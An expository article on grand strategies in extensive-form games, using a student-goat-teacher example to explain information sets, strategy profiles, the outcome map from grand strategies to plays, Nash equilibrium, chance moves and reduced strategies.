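# Grand Strategies in Extensive-Form Games: How Choices at Information Sets Determine Plays

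## Game trees, information sets and two ways to randomise

An extensive-form game is a model of a situation in which several players make decisions one after another. It specifies who can do what and when, what each player knows at that moment, and how much each player likes every way the game can go. Chess, poker and wage negotiations can all be modelled this way. A simpler kind of model lists each player's possible plans and puts the results in a table. The extensive form also includes the order of the moves and the gaps in what the players know, which the table leaves out.

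In *The Category of Node-and-Choice Extensive-Form Games*, Streufert (2020) uses the term "grand strategy" for a collection of decisions, one for every situation in which any player might have to decide. A grand strategy determines the whole course of the game, but a spectator who sees only how the game went usually can't tell which grand strategy produced it.

The extensive form belongs to non-cooperative game theory, which Bonanno (2015) describes as the study of players who cannot sign binding contracts with one another. Only the players' decisions, and perhaps chance, may determine the result, so the rules must be complete. *Trees and Extensive Forms* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2005) treats the extensive form as the formal device for checking that the rules are complete.

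### A student, a goat and a teacher

Streufert works through one small game whose structure resembles a well-known 1975 example by Reinhard Selten. A student either does her homework (a, for acceptable) or doesn't (b, for bad). If she does, a goat that knows the homework is finished either takes a nap (g, for good), which ends the game, or eats it (d, for dumb). If the student has nothing to hand in, the teacher must excuse her (e) or fail her (f) without knowing whether she never did the work or the goat ate it.

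```
0 (student)
├─ a → 1 (goat)
│      ├─ g → 2
│      └─ d → 4 (teacher)
│             ├─ e → 7
│             └─ f → 8
└─ b → 3 (teacher)
       ├─ e → 5
       └─ f → 6
```

The numbered points are nodes. Node 0, where the game starts, is the root. Players choose at the decision nodes 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the game ends at the terminal nodes 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The diagram is a tree because every node except the root has exactly one immediate predecessor, and tracing predecessors back from any node leads to the root in finitely many steps.

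Each node therefore identifies the entire history of play that led to it. The teacher excuses the student on the way to both node 5 and node 7, but these are different nodes because different things happened earlier. Similarly, if two different orders of moves lead to the same chess position, that position counts as two nodes. Models with loops, in which play can return to an earlier state, are not extensive-form games in this sense.

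A play is a complete path through the tree, from the root either to a terminal node or on for ever. Formally it is a maximal chain: a set of nodes, any two of which stand in the order "earlier" and "later", to which no further node can be added without spoiling that order. The homework game has five plays, all finite. Payoffs attach to whole plays rather than to single choices, and Streufert's numbers are these:

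| Play | What happens | Student | Goat | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2} | Homework done, goat naps | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {0, 1, 4, 7} | Homework done and eaten, student excused | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {0, 1, 4, 8} | Homework done and eaten, student failed | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| {0, 3, 5} | Homework not done, student excused | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {0, 3, 6} | Homework not done, student failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The student would most like to get away with doing nothing, and she dreads failing after she has done the work. The goat just likes eating homework. The teacher wants to avoid excusing a student who did nothing or failing one who did the work.

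As long as nobody randomises, only the order of these payoffs matters. Streufert draws a second version of the game in which the student gets 3 instead of 1 from play {0, 3, 5}, and counts the two versions as equivalent because every player ranks the plays the same way in both. The payoffs affect what the players would want to do, but the tree alone determines which play a grand strategy leads to.

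### Information sets and choices

An information set is a set of decision nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. The teacher's is {3, 4}, because the teacher doesn't know which of those two nodes the game has reached. The student's is {0} and the goat's is {1}, since both know where they are when they move. Every decision node belongs to exactly one information set, and exactly one player moves at each set.

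The same choices must be available at every node of an information set. If the teacher could fail the student at node 4 but not at node 3, she could tell the two nodes apart by looking at her available choices. Streufert builds this requirement into the definitions by starting from choices. For each choice c, he collects all the nodes at which c is feasible, and he requires that any two such collections be either identical or disjoint. These collections are the information sets. In the homework game, a and b both give {0}, g and d both give {1}, and e and f both give {3, 4}.

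By convention, two different information sets in this construction never share a choice. Everyday descriptions often break this convention. For example, a poker player can fold in the first round or in the third, and most people would call that the same action, but under the convention they are two choices with different labels. Streufert (2019), in *The Category of Node-and-Choice Forms*, remarks that writers tend to say "choice" when they adopt the convention and "action" when they don't, and that the convention makes no substantive difference, because a modeller can always add labels until each information set has its own. Because each label then belongs to only one information set, a plan can be written briefly as a set of labels, such as {a, d, f}, without stating where each one applies.

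Information sets also let a tree represent simultaneous moves. Suppose Alice picks top or bottom while Bob picks left or right, and neither sees the other's choice. This is the simplest example in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021). A tree has to put one player first. If Bob goes first, Alice has two nodes, one after left and one after right. The modeller places both in one information set, so Alice knows no more than if they had moved together.

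### Chance

Many games contain events that no player controls, such as the shuffle of a deck. The standard way to model them is to add a player, called chance or nature, who owns decision nodes as the others do but has no preferences and makes each choice with a probability fixed by the description of the game. In *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger say only that chance, if present, counts as one of the players.

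Suppose, for example, that a leaking roof replaces the goat and ruins a quarter of all finished homework. Node 1 is then a chance node, with probability 3/4 on g and 1/4 on d. If the teacher fails everyone who comes to her without homework, a student who does the work gets 0 three times in four and −1 otherwise, an average of −1/4.

Averaging payoffs requires more information than ranking them. With the payoffs in the table, an even gamble between the student's best play and her worst is worth 0 to her, the same as a quiet afternoon with a sleeping goat. If her best payoff were 3 instead of 1 and the others stayed the same, the gamble would be worth 1, although her ranking of the five plays would not change. Once probabilities are involved, the payoffs therefore have to express how strongly a player prefers one play to another when gambles are on offer, and Streufert's two versions of the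 game may no longer be equivalent.

Because chance counts as a player, a grand strategy also includes one choice for each of chance's information sets. The probabilities of chance's moves then serve as weights on those choices.

### Where the model came from

Bonanno traces game theory to Ernst Zermelo in 1913 and John von Neumann in 1928, and dates its breakthrough to von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The book introduced the extensive form, though not quite as the diagram above shows it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated a node as the set of outcomes that can still occur once play reaches it.

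The outcomes of the homework game correspond to its five plays, so we can label each outcome with the number of its terminal node. Each node is then the set of outcomes still possible when play reaches it. The root is {2, 5, 6, 7, 8}, node 1 is {2, 7, 8}, node 3 is {5, 6} and node 4 is {7, 8}. Moving forward in the game rules out outcomes, so one node comes before another when it contains the other as a subset. Two nodes that share an outcome lie on a common path, so one of them contains the other.

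Harold Kuhn replaced this in 1953 with a graph whose nodes are abstract points joined by edges. He thought that a geometrical model "clarifies the delicate problem of information" (quoted by Heymann and colleagues), and most later writers have followed him. The two representations are interchangeable in ordinary cases. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger showed that the nodes of a tree can be recast as sets of plays without loss, provided the tree has no idle nodes, meaning nodes with only one way forward. An idle node and its successor would lie on exactly the same plays, so they would become the same set.

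In their 1994 textbook, Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein instead identify a node with the sequence of choices that leads to it, so node 4 becomes (a, d). The vocabulary varies even more than the notation. Nodes are also called "histories", "vertices" or "states", and choices are also called "actions" or "alternatives". *The Category Gm for Extensive-Form Games* (2021) uses the same homework story, with a dog in place of the goat, and the term "runs" for plays.

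One line of work does without the tree. Kuhn started with the order of moves and then added information. In 1971, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen started instead with what each decision maker can observe, and an order of moves followed only if the pattern of observations allowed one. Heymann and colleagues build their games on his model, but they grant that a tree is better for following how a game unfolds step by step, and grand strategies use the tree for this purpose.

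### Strategies and two ways to randomise

A player's strategy is a set containing exactly one choice from each of that player's information sets. Let C_i be the set of player i's choices, and F(H) the set of choices feasible at the information set H. A strategy for i is then a set S_i ⊆ C_i such that S_i ∩ F(H) has exactly one member for every information set H that belongs to i. In the homework game, the student's strategies are {a} and {b}, the goat's are {g} and {d}, and the teacher's are {e} and {f}.

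The teacher has two decision nodes but only two strategies. She can't plan to excuse the student at node 4 and fail her at node 3, because she won't know which node she is at. Kuhn expressed the same restriction differently, by defining a strategy as a rule that assigns an option to each of the player's nodes and assigns the same option throughout an information set.

Players sometimes gain by being unpredictable, as when bluffing at cards, and game theorists distinguish two ways to randomise a plan. The difference doesn't appear in the homework game because each player has only one information set. In a modified version, the student, rather than the goat, decides at node 1 whether to hand in the finished homework (g) or feed it to the goat (d). She then has two information sets, {0} and {1}, and four strategies: {a, g}, {a, d}, {b, g} and {b, d}.

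A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over whole strategies, from which the player draws once before the game begins. For instance, the student tosses one fair coin at breakfast. She follows {a, g} all day if it lands heads and {b, d} if it lands tails.

A behaviour strategy assigns each information set a probability distribution over the choices feasible there. The player draws from that distribution independently each time she reaches the set. For example, the student tosses a fair coin at node 0 to choose a or b. If she reaches node 1, she tosses again to choose g or d.

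Under both plans she does her homework half the time. With the single toss, finished homework always reaches the teacher, because a and g come up together, but with separate tosses half of it goes to the goat. Suppose again that the teacher fails everyone who comes to her without homework. The mixed strategy then gives probability 1/2 each to the plays {0, 1, 2} and {0, 3, 6}. The behaviour strategy gives 1/2 to {0, 3, 6} and 1/4 each to {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 4, 8}.

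Kuhn suggested imagining a separate agent for each information set, which suits behaviour strategies well. The student's agents at nodes 0 and 1 each have their own coin and randomise independently. Under a mixed strategy, all the agents meet before the game and make one random draw that determines what each of them will do.

The meeting is not always necessary. The student could reproduce the effect of her breakfast coin with separate draws, by tossing a coin at node 0 and choosing g for certain at node 1. Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall, meaning one who never forgets what she knew or chose at her earlier information sets, can reproduce the effect of any mixed strategy with separate draws.

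## What a grand strategy is and why it determines exactly one play

A player's strategy contains one choice from each of that player's information sets, and a grand strategy contains one choice from every information set in the game, whoever moves there. Let C be the set of all choices in the game. Streufert defines a grand strategy as a set S ⊆ C such that S ∩ F(H) has exactly one member for every information set H.

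In the homework game, a grand strategy consists of a or b for the student, g or d for the goat, and e or f for the teacher. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 grand strategies, such as {a, g, e} and {b, d, f}, which the outcome map table below lists in full. The set {a, b, f} isn't a grand strategy, because it has two choices for the student and none for the goat. If the teacher could tell node 3 from node 4, she would have two information sets instead of one, and the game would have 16 grand strategies.

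A grand strategy also includes choices for situations that never arise. Under {b, g, e} the student skips her homework, but the set still contains g, the goat's choice if she had finished it. The definition can't leave such choices out in advance, because the information sets that play reaches depend on the rest of the grand strategy. These choices also matter to the players, since a student considering a switch from b to a needs to know what the goat would do next.

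A set of labels alone is enough only because, by convention, different information sets never share a choice. Milchtaich (2026) adopts the same convention in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* and points out that a label then also identifies the player who moves.

Streufert (2023), in *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game*, doesn't use the convention. One example adapts the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Each day a wolf either attacks a kid or holds off. If it attacks, the kid cries involuntarily, the town runs to the rescue or stays at home, and the game ends. If the wolf holds off, the kid can cry anyway or keep quiet, and another day follows. The town can't distinguish a real cry from a false one.

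The town can run or stay at home every time it hears a cry, so the label "run" doesn't identify the occasion. Streufert therefore defines a grand strategy here as a function that assigns a feasible action to each information set. (He uses "situation", a slightly more general term.) With longer labels, such as "run on the second day, after a false cry that the town ignored", a grand strategy would again be a set of choices.

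### The same thing as a strategy profile

Most game theorists work instead with strategy profiles, which some call strategy combinations. A profile lists one strategy for each player and contains the same information as a grand strategy. Player i's strategy in the profile is S ∩ C_i, the set of choices in the grand strategy S that belong to player i. The union of all the players' strategies is S.

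Streufert proves that this map between grand strategies and profiles is a bijection. The proof depends on the facts that no choice belongs to two players and that all the choices feasible at an information set belong to the player who moves there.

If S is a grand strategy, then S ∩ C_i is a strategy for player i. For each of i's information sets H, S contains exactly one choice in F(H). All the choices in F(H) belong to i, so that choice remains when the other players' choices are discarded from S.

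Conversely, the union of one strategy for each player is a grand strategy. At any information set H, the strategy of the player who moves there contains exactly one member of F(H), and the other players' strategies contain none. The union therefore contains exactly one choice from H, as a grand strategy must.

Splitting and merging also undo each other. If we split S and merge the pieces, we recover S, because every choice in S belongs to some player. If we merge a profile and split the result, each player gets back their original strategy, because the other players' strategies contain none of that player's choices.

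In the homework game, {b, d, f} corresponds to the profile ({b}, {d}, {f}). In the modified version, where the student rather than the goat moves at node 1, it corresponds to ({b, d}, {f}). The profile now lists two strategies instead of three, but the grand strategy is the same set. If we added a headmaster who never makes a decision, his only strategy would be the empty set, which would add an entry to every profile without changing any grand strategy.

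Streufert uses grand strategies because they save notation by leaving the players out. The saving is clearest when we want to know which action is chosen at a node t. With a profile, the usual procedure, given in *Games in Extensive Form* (Etessami 2016), is to find which player moves at t, take that player's strategy, and read off the action it prescribes. With a grand strategy, we take the one member of S that is feasible at t. Profiles are more convenient for studying one player's incentives, and the bijection lets us switch between grand strategies and profiles.

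Terms vary between papers. In the dynamic-programming paper, Streufert shortens "grand strategy" to "strategy", which elsewhere means a single player's plan. He notes that in a one-player game with perfect information (where every information set has one node), a grand strategy reduces to what dynamic programming calls a policy function. Milchtaich's strategy profiles can list behaviour strategies as well as ordinary ones, so only profiles without randomising correspond to grand strategies.

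### Why there is exactly one play

For a decision node t and a choice c feasible there, Streufert writes t ⊗ c for the node that c leads to. In the homework game, 3 ⊗ f = 6. Every node except the root arises in this way from exactly one decision node and one choice. Let q(t) be the choice that leads to t, so q(6) = f.

The claim is that for every grand strategy S, exactly one play Z has q(t) in S for every node t in Z other than the root. In other words, exactly one complete path through the tree uses only choices from S.

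It helps to think of the tree as a table. Streufert (2023), in *Specifying a Game-Theoretic Extensive Form as an Abstract 5-ary Relation*, describes a game by listing every edge of its tree in a row of its own, with the player, the situation, the decision node, the action and the node that follows. The homework game has eight edges. A grand strategy selects one edge at each of the four decision nodes, and {b, d, f} selects these:

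| Decision node | Choice in S | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | 3 |
| 1 | d | 4 |
| 3 | f | 6 |
| 4 | f | 8 |

We start at node 0 and follow the table to node 3, then to node 6. Node 6 has no row because the game ends there. The play is {0, 3, 6}, and we never needed the rows for nodes 1 and 4.

The general proof follows the same procedure. Let S be any grand strategy and t any decision node. The node t lies in exactly one information set H, and F(H) is the set of choices feasible at t. Since S contains exactly one member of F(H), it contains exactly one choice c that is feasible at t. Let ε(t) = t ⊗ c, so that ε assigns each decision node the one successor reached by a choice in S.

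Applying ε repeatedly, starting at the root, gives nodes t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on. The sequence ends if it reaches a terminal node. The root and these nodes form a path that uses only choices from S.

We still have to check that this path is a play, meaning that no other node can be added to the chain. Suppose first that the path ends at a terminal node. Any added node would have to come before or after that terminal node. No node comes after it, and the path already contains every node before it, since we can trace its predecessors back to the root one at a time.

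If the path never ends, suppose we could add another node x and still have a chain. Every node is finitely many steps from the root, so let k be the number of steps to x. The node t₍ₖ₊₁₎ is farther from the root than x, so it can't come before x. Since the two nodes belong to the same chain, x must come before t₍ₖ₊₁₎. But the path contains all the predecessors of t₍ₖ₊₁₎, so x was already on it.

This proves that at least one play uses only choices from S. To show there is no other, let Z be any play with this property. Z contains the root, because the root comes before every other node and we could add it to any chain that lacked it.

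Now suppose that Z contains the path as far as some decision node t. Z can't stop at t, because we could then add one of t's successors. It can't skip a step either, because we could add the missing node. The next node in Z is therefore t ⊗ c for some choice c feasible at t. By assumption c is in S, and S contains only one choice feasible at t. So the next node in Z is ε(t), which is also the next node on the path.

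By induction, Z contains the whole path. The path is a maximal chain, so Z can't contain anything else and therefore equals the path. Streufert's proof uses essentially the same argument but treats finite and infinite plays separately, in nine numbered claims.

### What the proof does and does not need

Without the requirement of exactly one choice per information set, a set of choices might not determine exactly one play. The set {b, d} has no choice for the teacher, so its path stops at node 3, before the game ends. The set {b, d, e, f} has two choices for the teacher, so the plays {0, 3, 5} and {0, 3, 6} both use only choices from it.

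The game doesn't have to be finite. In the wolf game, suppose the wolf never attacks, the kid always cries and the town always stays at home. Each day takes three steps, and the path goes on forever. If we change only the wolf's choice on the third day of this path, so that it attacks, the path ends two steps later with the town still at home. The game has infinitely many information sets, and the kid alone has uncountably many strategies, but each grand strategy still determines one play. The proof does require every node to be finitely many steps from the root, which rules out games in continuous time.

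The proof also assumes nothing about memory. In the dynamic-programming paper, Streufert constructs the same map from grand strategies to plays without assuming perfect recall or ruling out absentmindedness, where a play passes through one information set more than once. Memory affects which nodes a player can tell apart, and therefore which grand strategies exist. But once we have a grand strategy S, each step depends only on the current node and the one choice in S that is feasible there. If a player returns to an information set without remembering the first visit, the same choice in S applies again and still leads to a single next node.

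The result also doesn't depend on the number of players, since Streufert proves it for a structure that has nodes and choices but no players. In a one-player game, a grand strategy is that player's strategy. The proof doesn't use payoffs either, so a grand strategy determines a play whether or not its choices are sensible.

### The outcome map

Because each grand strategy determines exactly one play, we can define a function ζ that sends each grand strategy to its play. Streufert calls it the grand-strategy-to-play function, and in the dynamic-programming paper the outcome function. For the homework game it is:

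| Grand strategy S | Play ζ(S) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| {a, g, e} | {0, 1, 2} | Homework done, goat naps |
| {a, g, f} | {0, 1, 2} | Homework done, goat naps |
| {a, d, e} | {0, 1, 4, 7} | Homework done and eaten, student excused |
| {a, d, f} | {0, 1, 4, 8} | Homework done and eaten, student failed |
| {b, g, e} | {0, 3, 5} | Homework not done, student excused |
| {b, g, f} | {0, 3, 6} | Homework not done, student failed |
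| {b, d, e} | {0, 3, 5} | Homework not done, student excused |
| {b, d, f} | {0, 3, 6} | Homework not done, student failed |

All five plays appear in the table, three of them twice, so ζ is a function but not a one-to-one function.

Streufert proves that if we rename the nodes and choices throughout a game, the renamed grand strategy leads to the renamed play. His paper on 5-ary relations has the same tree, with a dog instead of the goat and with 2 and 3 as the teacher's two nodes. In that version, the set {b, d, f} leads to {0, 2, 5}, which is again the play where the teacher fails a student who did no homework.

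### From plays to the normal form

Player i's payoff function U_i assigns a number to each play, and ζ assigns a play to each grand strategy. Applying ζ and then U_i to a grand strategy S gives U_i(ζ(S)), player i's payoff when everyone follows S. By the bijection between grand strategies and strategy profiles, this payoff is also a function of the strategy profile.

The result is a strategic-form game, also called a normal-form game, which consists of the players, their strategies and a payoff for each player from each profile. As Bonanno says, every extensive-form game has one. For the homework game it looks like this, with the payoffs in the order student, goat, teacher:

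| | g, e | d, e | g, f | d, f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −1, 1, 0 |
| b | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The student's choice determines the row. The goat's and the teacher's choices together determine the column.

The table is small here because each player has only one information set. Etessami warns that the strategic form is generally exponentially larger than the tree. A player with twenty information sets and two choices at each has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strategies, and the table needs a row or column for each. He advises against building the table just to solve the game if it can be avoided.

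### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player could do better by changing their own strategy while everyone else keeps to theirs. Streufert expresses this directly in terms of grand strategies. To let player i deviate from S, remove i's choices and put in another of i's strategies, S_i⁺. The new set is (S \ C_i) ∪ S_i⁺, and the bijection guarantees that it is a grand strategy. So S is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every strategy S_i⁺ of that player,

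U_i(ζ(S)) ≥ U_i(ζ((S \ C_i) ∪ S_i⁺)).

Streufert's example is {b, d, f}, where the student does nothing, the goat would eat any finished homework, and the teacher fails anyone who comes without homework. Each player has only one alternative strategy, so there are three comparisons.

- If the student switches to a, the grand strategy becomes {a, d, f}. The goat eats her homework, she fails anyway, and her payoff falls from 0 to −1.
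- If the goat switches to g, the play remains {0, 3, 6}, because there is no homework to eat. The goat gets 0 either way.
- If the teacher switches to e, she excuses a student who did nothing, and her payoff falls from 1 to 0.

Nobody gains by switching, so {b, d, f} is a Nash equilibrium. The goat doesn't lose either, but the definition only requires that it doesn't gain.

Checking the other seven in the same way reveals one more equilibrium, {b, g, f}. It leads to the same play but is less convincing, because the goat would rather eat finished homework (payoff 1) than take a nap (payoff 0). The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't exclude it, since the goat's choice has no effect on the play as long as the student chooses b.

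In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a stricter concept called sequential equilibrium. As Milchtaich explains, each player's strategy must be optimal from each of that player's information sets onwards, including those that play never reaches, given the player's beliefs about what happened before. Those beliefs must also be consistent with the strategies. At node 1 the goat knows exactly where it is, and g is not optimal there, so {b, g, f} fails. The grand strategy {b, d, f} passes because the goat's plan to eat is optimal at node 1, and the teacher, who expects the student to have done nothing, is right to fail her.

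Some games have no equilibrium among their grand strategies. Etessami draws rock-paper-scissors as a tree in which one player moves first and the other player's three nodes form a single information set. None of the nine grand strategies is an equilibrium, because a player who loses or draws could have won by switching to a different move. The players can reach an equilibrium only by randomising. However, every finite game with perfect information has at least one equilibrium without randomising, by a theorem that Etessami credits to Zermelo and Kuhn.

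### When chance moves

If the game has chance moves, the result depends on whether the grand strategy includes chance's choices. If it does, S still determines exactly one play, because the proof holds regardless of who makes each choice or why.

Many authors define a strategy profile as a list of strategies for the real players only. Such a profile doesn't generally determine a play, because it doesn't specify the outcomes of chance moves. *Quantum realization of extensive games* (2010) therefore states that a profile determines how the game ends only if chance is excluded.

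If the players' choices are fixed but the outcomes of chance moves are not, those choices determine a probability distribution over plays rather than a single play. Etessami gives the formula for finite games. If a play departs from the players' strategies at any of their nodes, its probability is zero. Otherwise, its probability is the product of the probabilities of all the chance moves along it.

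In the version of the homework game where a leaking roof replaces the goat, g has probability 3/4 and d has probability 1/4. If the student does her homework and the teacher fails anyone who comes without it, the play {0, 1, 2} has probability 3/4, the play {0, 1, 4, 8} has probability 1/4, and the other three plays have probability zero. If the student does nothing instead, the play is {0, 3, 6} for certain, because that path has no chance move.

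The outcome map ζ gives the same answer. If the student chooses a and the teacher chooses f, two grand strategies are possible, {a, g, f} with probability 3/4 and {a, d, f} with probability 1/4, and ζ maps them to the two plays above. If the student chooses b instead, the two possibilities are {b, g, f} and {b, d, f}. Both lead to {0, 3, 6}, so that play has probability 1.

To get a strategic form for a game with chance, Etessami replaces each player's payoff with an expected payoff, which is the average over plays weighted by their probabilities. He stresses that this averaging has nothing to do with players who randomise, since the randomness is part of the game itself. For the leaking roof, the expected payoffs to the student and the teacher are:

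| | e | f |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 1 | −1/4, 3/4 |
| b | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The only equilibrium in this table is b with f. If the student switched to a, her expected payoff would fall from 0 to −1/4, and if the teacher switched to e, hers would fall from 1 to 0. We only need to check the student and the teacher, because chance, which determines whether the roof leaks, has no payoffs.

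## Why several grand strategies can lead to the same play

In the homework game, the outcome map ζ sends eight grand strategies to five plays, and three of those plays come from two grand strategies each.

The grand strategies in each pair differ only at an information set that the play never reaches. If the student does her homework and the goat naps, the game ends before the teacher chooses, so {a, g, e} and {a, g, f} lead to the same play. If the student does nothing, the goat never chooses, so it makes no difference whether the grand strategy contains g or d. Only the two plays in which the goat eats the homework go through all three information sets, so each results from only one grand strategy.

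### Counting the grand strategies behind a play

Say that a play crosses an information set if it contains one of the set's nodes, and misses the set otherwise. Take a finite game without absentmindedness, so that no play goes through the same information set twice. The number of grand strategies that lead to a play Z is then

N(Z) = the product of |F(H)| over all information sets H that Z misses,

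where |F(H)| is the number of choices feasible at H. If Z misses nothing, N(Z) = 1.

S leads to Z exactly when S contains the choice q(t) for every node t in Z after the root. If Z crosses H, it does so at a single node and takes a single choice there, so S must contain that choice. If Z misses H, none of the required choices comes from H, so S can contain any member of F(H). These free choices are independent, so the number of grand strategies leading to Z is the product of the sizes of F(H) over all the information sets H that Z misses. The argument fails with absentmindedness, because a play could return to an information set and take a different choice the second time, and no grand strategy contains both choices.

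Leyton-Brown and Wright's *Imperfect Information Extensive Form Games* includes a game in which player 1 first chooses A or B. After A, player 2 chooses C or D and the game ends. After B, player 2 chooses E or F. E ends the game, but after F player 1 chooses G or H. Both players see every move, so there are four information sets with two choices each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 grand strategies.

| Play | Decisions it misses | Grand strategies |
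|---|---|---|
| A, C | E or F, G or H | 4 |
| A, D | E or F, G or H | 4 |
| B, E | C or D, G or H | 4 |
| B, F, G | C or D | 2 |
| B, F, H | C or D | 2 |

The counts add up to 16 because each grand strategy leads to exactly one play. Only the play A, C has the payoffs 3 and 8. The normal form has one cell for each grand strategy, so these payoffs appear in four cells, one for each grand strategy that leads to A, C.

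Dividing N(Z) by the total number of grand strategies gives the share that lead to Z. The factors for the information sets that Z misses cancel, leaving the product of 1/|F(H)| over the sets that Z crosses. So if a play crosses two information sets with two choices each, a quarter of all grand strategies lead to it, however large the rest of the tree is.

Short plays therefore take up most of the normal form. The textbook *Sequential Games* (2026) has an example in which a referee puts a dollar on the table and player 1 takes it or leaves it. If she leaves it, the referee adds another dollar and player 2 can take both, and so on for four turns. If nobody takes the money, it goes to the player who didn't have the last turn. Of the 16 grand strategies, eight end the game on the first turn, four on the second, two on the third and one on the fourth, and the remaining one leads to nobody taking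 the money. With twenty turns, 2¹⁹ = 524,288 grand strategies would lead to player 1 taking the first dollar.

In an infinite game, infinitely many grand strategies can lead to the same play. For example, if the wolf attacks on the first day, the play doesn't reach any of the later days' information sets, so uncountably many grand strategies lead to it.

### When the map is one-to-one

The map ζ is one-to-one exactly when every play that comes from a grand strategy crosses every information set that has at least two choices. Sets with only one choice don't matter, because all grand strategies make the same choice there.

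Suppose the play ζ(S) doesn't reach some information set with two or more choices. We can change the choice S makes at that set, and the new grand strategy still leads to ζ(S), so ζ isn't one-to-one. If instead every play ζ(S) reaches every information set with two or more choices, we can recover S from ζ(S) by looking at which choice the play takes at each of these sets. This works even with absentmindedness, because a play that comes from S takes the same choice each time it returns to a set.

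Games with simultaneous moves meet the condition. Rock-paper-scissors has nine grand strategies and nine plays, and anyone who sees the two hands knows both players' complete strategies. The moves don't need a fixed order. Suppose a quizmaster secretly decides which of two contestants answers first, and each contestant then says yes or no without knowing whether the other has already spoken. Every play crosses all three information sets, so the eight grand strategies lead to eight different plays.

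The condition fails whenever someone can respond to an earlier move. If the second player in rock-paper-scissors could see the first player's hand, she would have three information sets instead of one. The game would still have nine plays but 3 × 3³ = 81 grand strategies, nine for each play. The condition also fails for a single person who makes two decisions in a row, with two options each time, and remembers the first when she makes the second. She has three information sets and eight grand strategies, but there are only four plays.

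### Sharing a play and being equivalent

The grand strategies {b, g, f} and {b, d, f} differ only in the goat's choice and lead to the same play. But g and d are still different plans for the goat, because if the student chooses a, g ends the game at node 2, while d sends her to the teacher with no homework.

Sharing a play is a relation between two grand strategies, each of which settles what everyone does. Equivalence is a relation between two strategies of one player, and it compares them against everything the others might do. Two strategies S_i and S_i⁺ of player i are equivalent if

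ζ((S \ C_i) ∪ S_i) = ζ((S \ C_i) ∪ S_i⁺) for every grand strategy S.

Two strategies of a player aren't equivalent if they lead to different plays for even one S. In the homework game, no player has two equivalent strategies, even though ζ maps several grand strategies to the same play.

In the modified version, where the student herself moves at node 1, her strategies {b, g} and {b, d} are equivalent because b keeps her away from node 1 whatever the teacher does. In the original game, b also keeps play away from node 1 and makes g and d irrelevant, but b is the student's choice, and the goat can't count on her making it.

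The following test for equivalence is quicker than going through all the other players' strategies. A strategy allows an information set if play can reach that set while the player follows the strategy. Two strategies of player i are equivalent exactly when they allow the same information sets of player i and prescribe the same choice at each of them. Kuhn proved this in 1953. *Sequential Games* proves it for games where everyone observes all past moves. It calls strategies "realization equivalent" if they always lead to the same play and "behaviorally equivalent" if they pass the test.

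For one direction, suppose that two strategies of player i lead to different plays when the other players make the same choices. Both plays start at the root, so there is a last node t that they share, and they leave it by different choices. The other players make the same choices in both plays, so player i must move at t. Both strategies therefore allow the information set that contains t but choose differently there, so they fail the test.

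Conversely, if two strategies fail the test, one of them allows an information set H that the other either doesn't allow or treats differently. The other players can make choices that, together with the first strategy, lead to H. Against those same choices, the second strategy either doesn't reach H or makes a different choice there. So the two plays differ, and the strategies aren't equivalent.

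### Reduced strategies

We get a reduced strategy by dropping a strategy's choices at information sets that the strategy doesn't allow. Equivalent strategies have the same reduced strategy. In the modified homework game, {b, g} and {b, d} both reduce to {b}, while {a, g} and {a, d} stay as they are, so the student has four strategies but only three reduced strategies.

To count the strategies that merge into one reduced strategy, we use a formula like the one for plays, multiplying |F(H)| over player i's own information sets H that the strategy doesn't allow. For {b}, there is one such set, with two choices, so two strategies merge.

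In the dollar game with four turns, player 1 has two turns and four strategies. In two of these, she takes the first dollar, which ends the game, so they differ only in what she would do on a second turn she never reaches. They merge into "take at once", which leaves her with three reduced strategies, and player 2 also has three. The reduction is much greater in longer games. A player with twenty turns has over a million strategies but only 21 reduced ones, one for each turn on which she could first take and one for never taking.

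Different pairs of reduced strategies can still lead to the same play. The four-turn game has nine such pairs but only five plays. If player 1 takes the first dollar, player 2's choice among his three reduced strategies doesn't affect the play. Those strategies still aren't equivalent, because they can lead to different plays if she leaves the dollar. Reduction removes only the redundancy that comes from a player's own choices, not from other players' choices. It doesn't change the strategies in the original homework game.

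Many authors merge strategies that give the same payoffs, rather than only those that lead to the same play, which can merge more of them. Suppose that in the modified homework game the school forbids excuses, so the teacher must fail anyone without homework. The student gets 0 and the teacher gets 1 whether the student does nothing or does the homework and hands it in. Merging by payoffs treats these two strategies as the same, although they lead to different plays. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger warn in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms* that a table of payoffs doesn't show whether a tie is a coincidence like this one or results from the tree itself.

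Sometimes a reduced table is the ordinary table of another tree. In the modified homework game, we could let the student choose once, at the root, among doing nothing, doing the work and handing it in, and doing the work and feeding it to the goat. Her strategies in the new tree would be her reduced strategies in the old one. Game theorists call this change coalescing moves, and it is one of four transformations that Thompson defined in 1952. He proved that, apart from differences in labels, two finite games have the same reduced normal form if and only if a series of these transformations turns one into the other, as *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (2019) recounts.

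It doesn't always work, though. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger give a counterexample with the same structure as the dollar game with three turns, where player 1 moves on the first and third. The reduced table, with plays in the cells, is:

| | Player 2 takes | Player 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at once | ends on turn 1 | ends on turn 1 |
| Player 1 leaves, then takes | ends on turn 2 | ends on turn 3 |
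| Player 1 leaves twice | ends on turn 2 | nobody takes |

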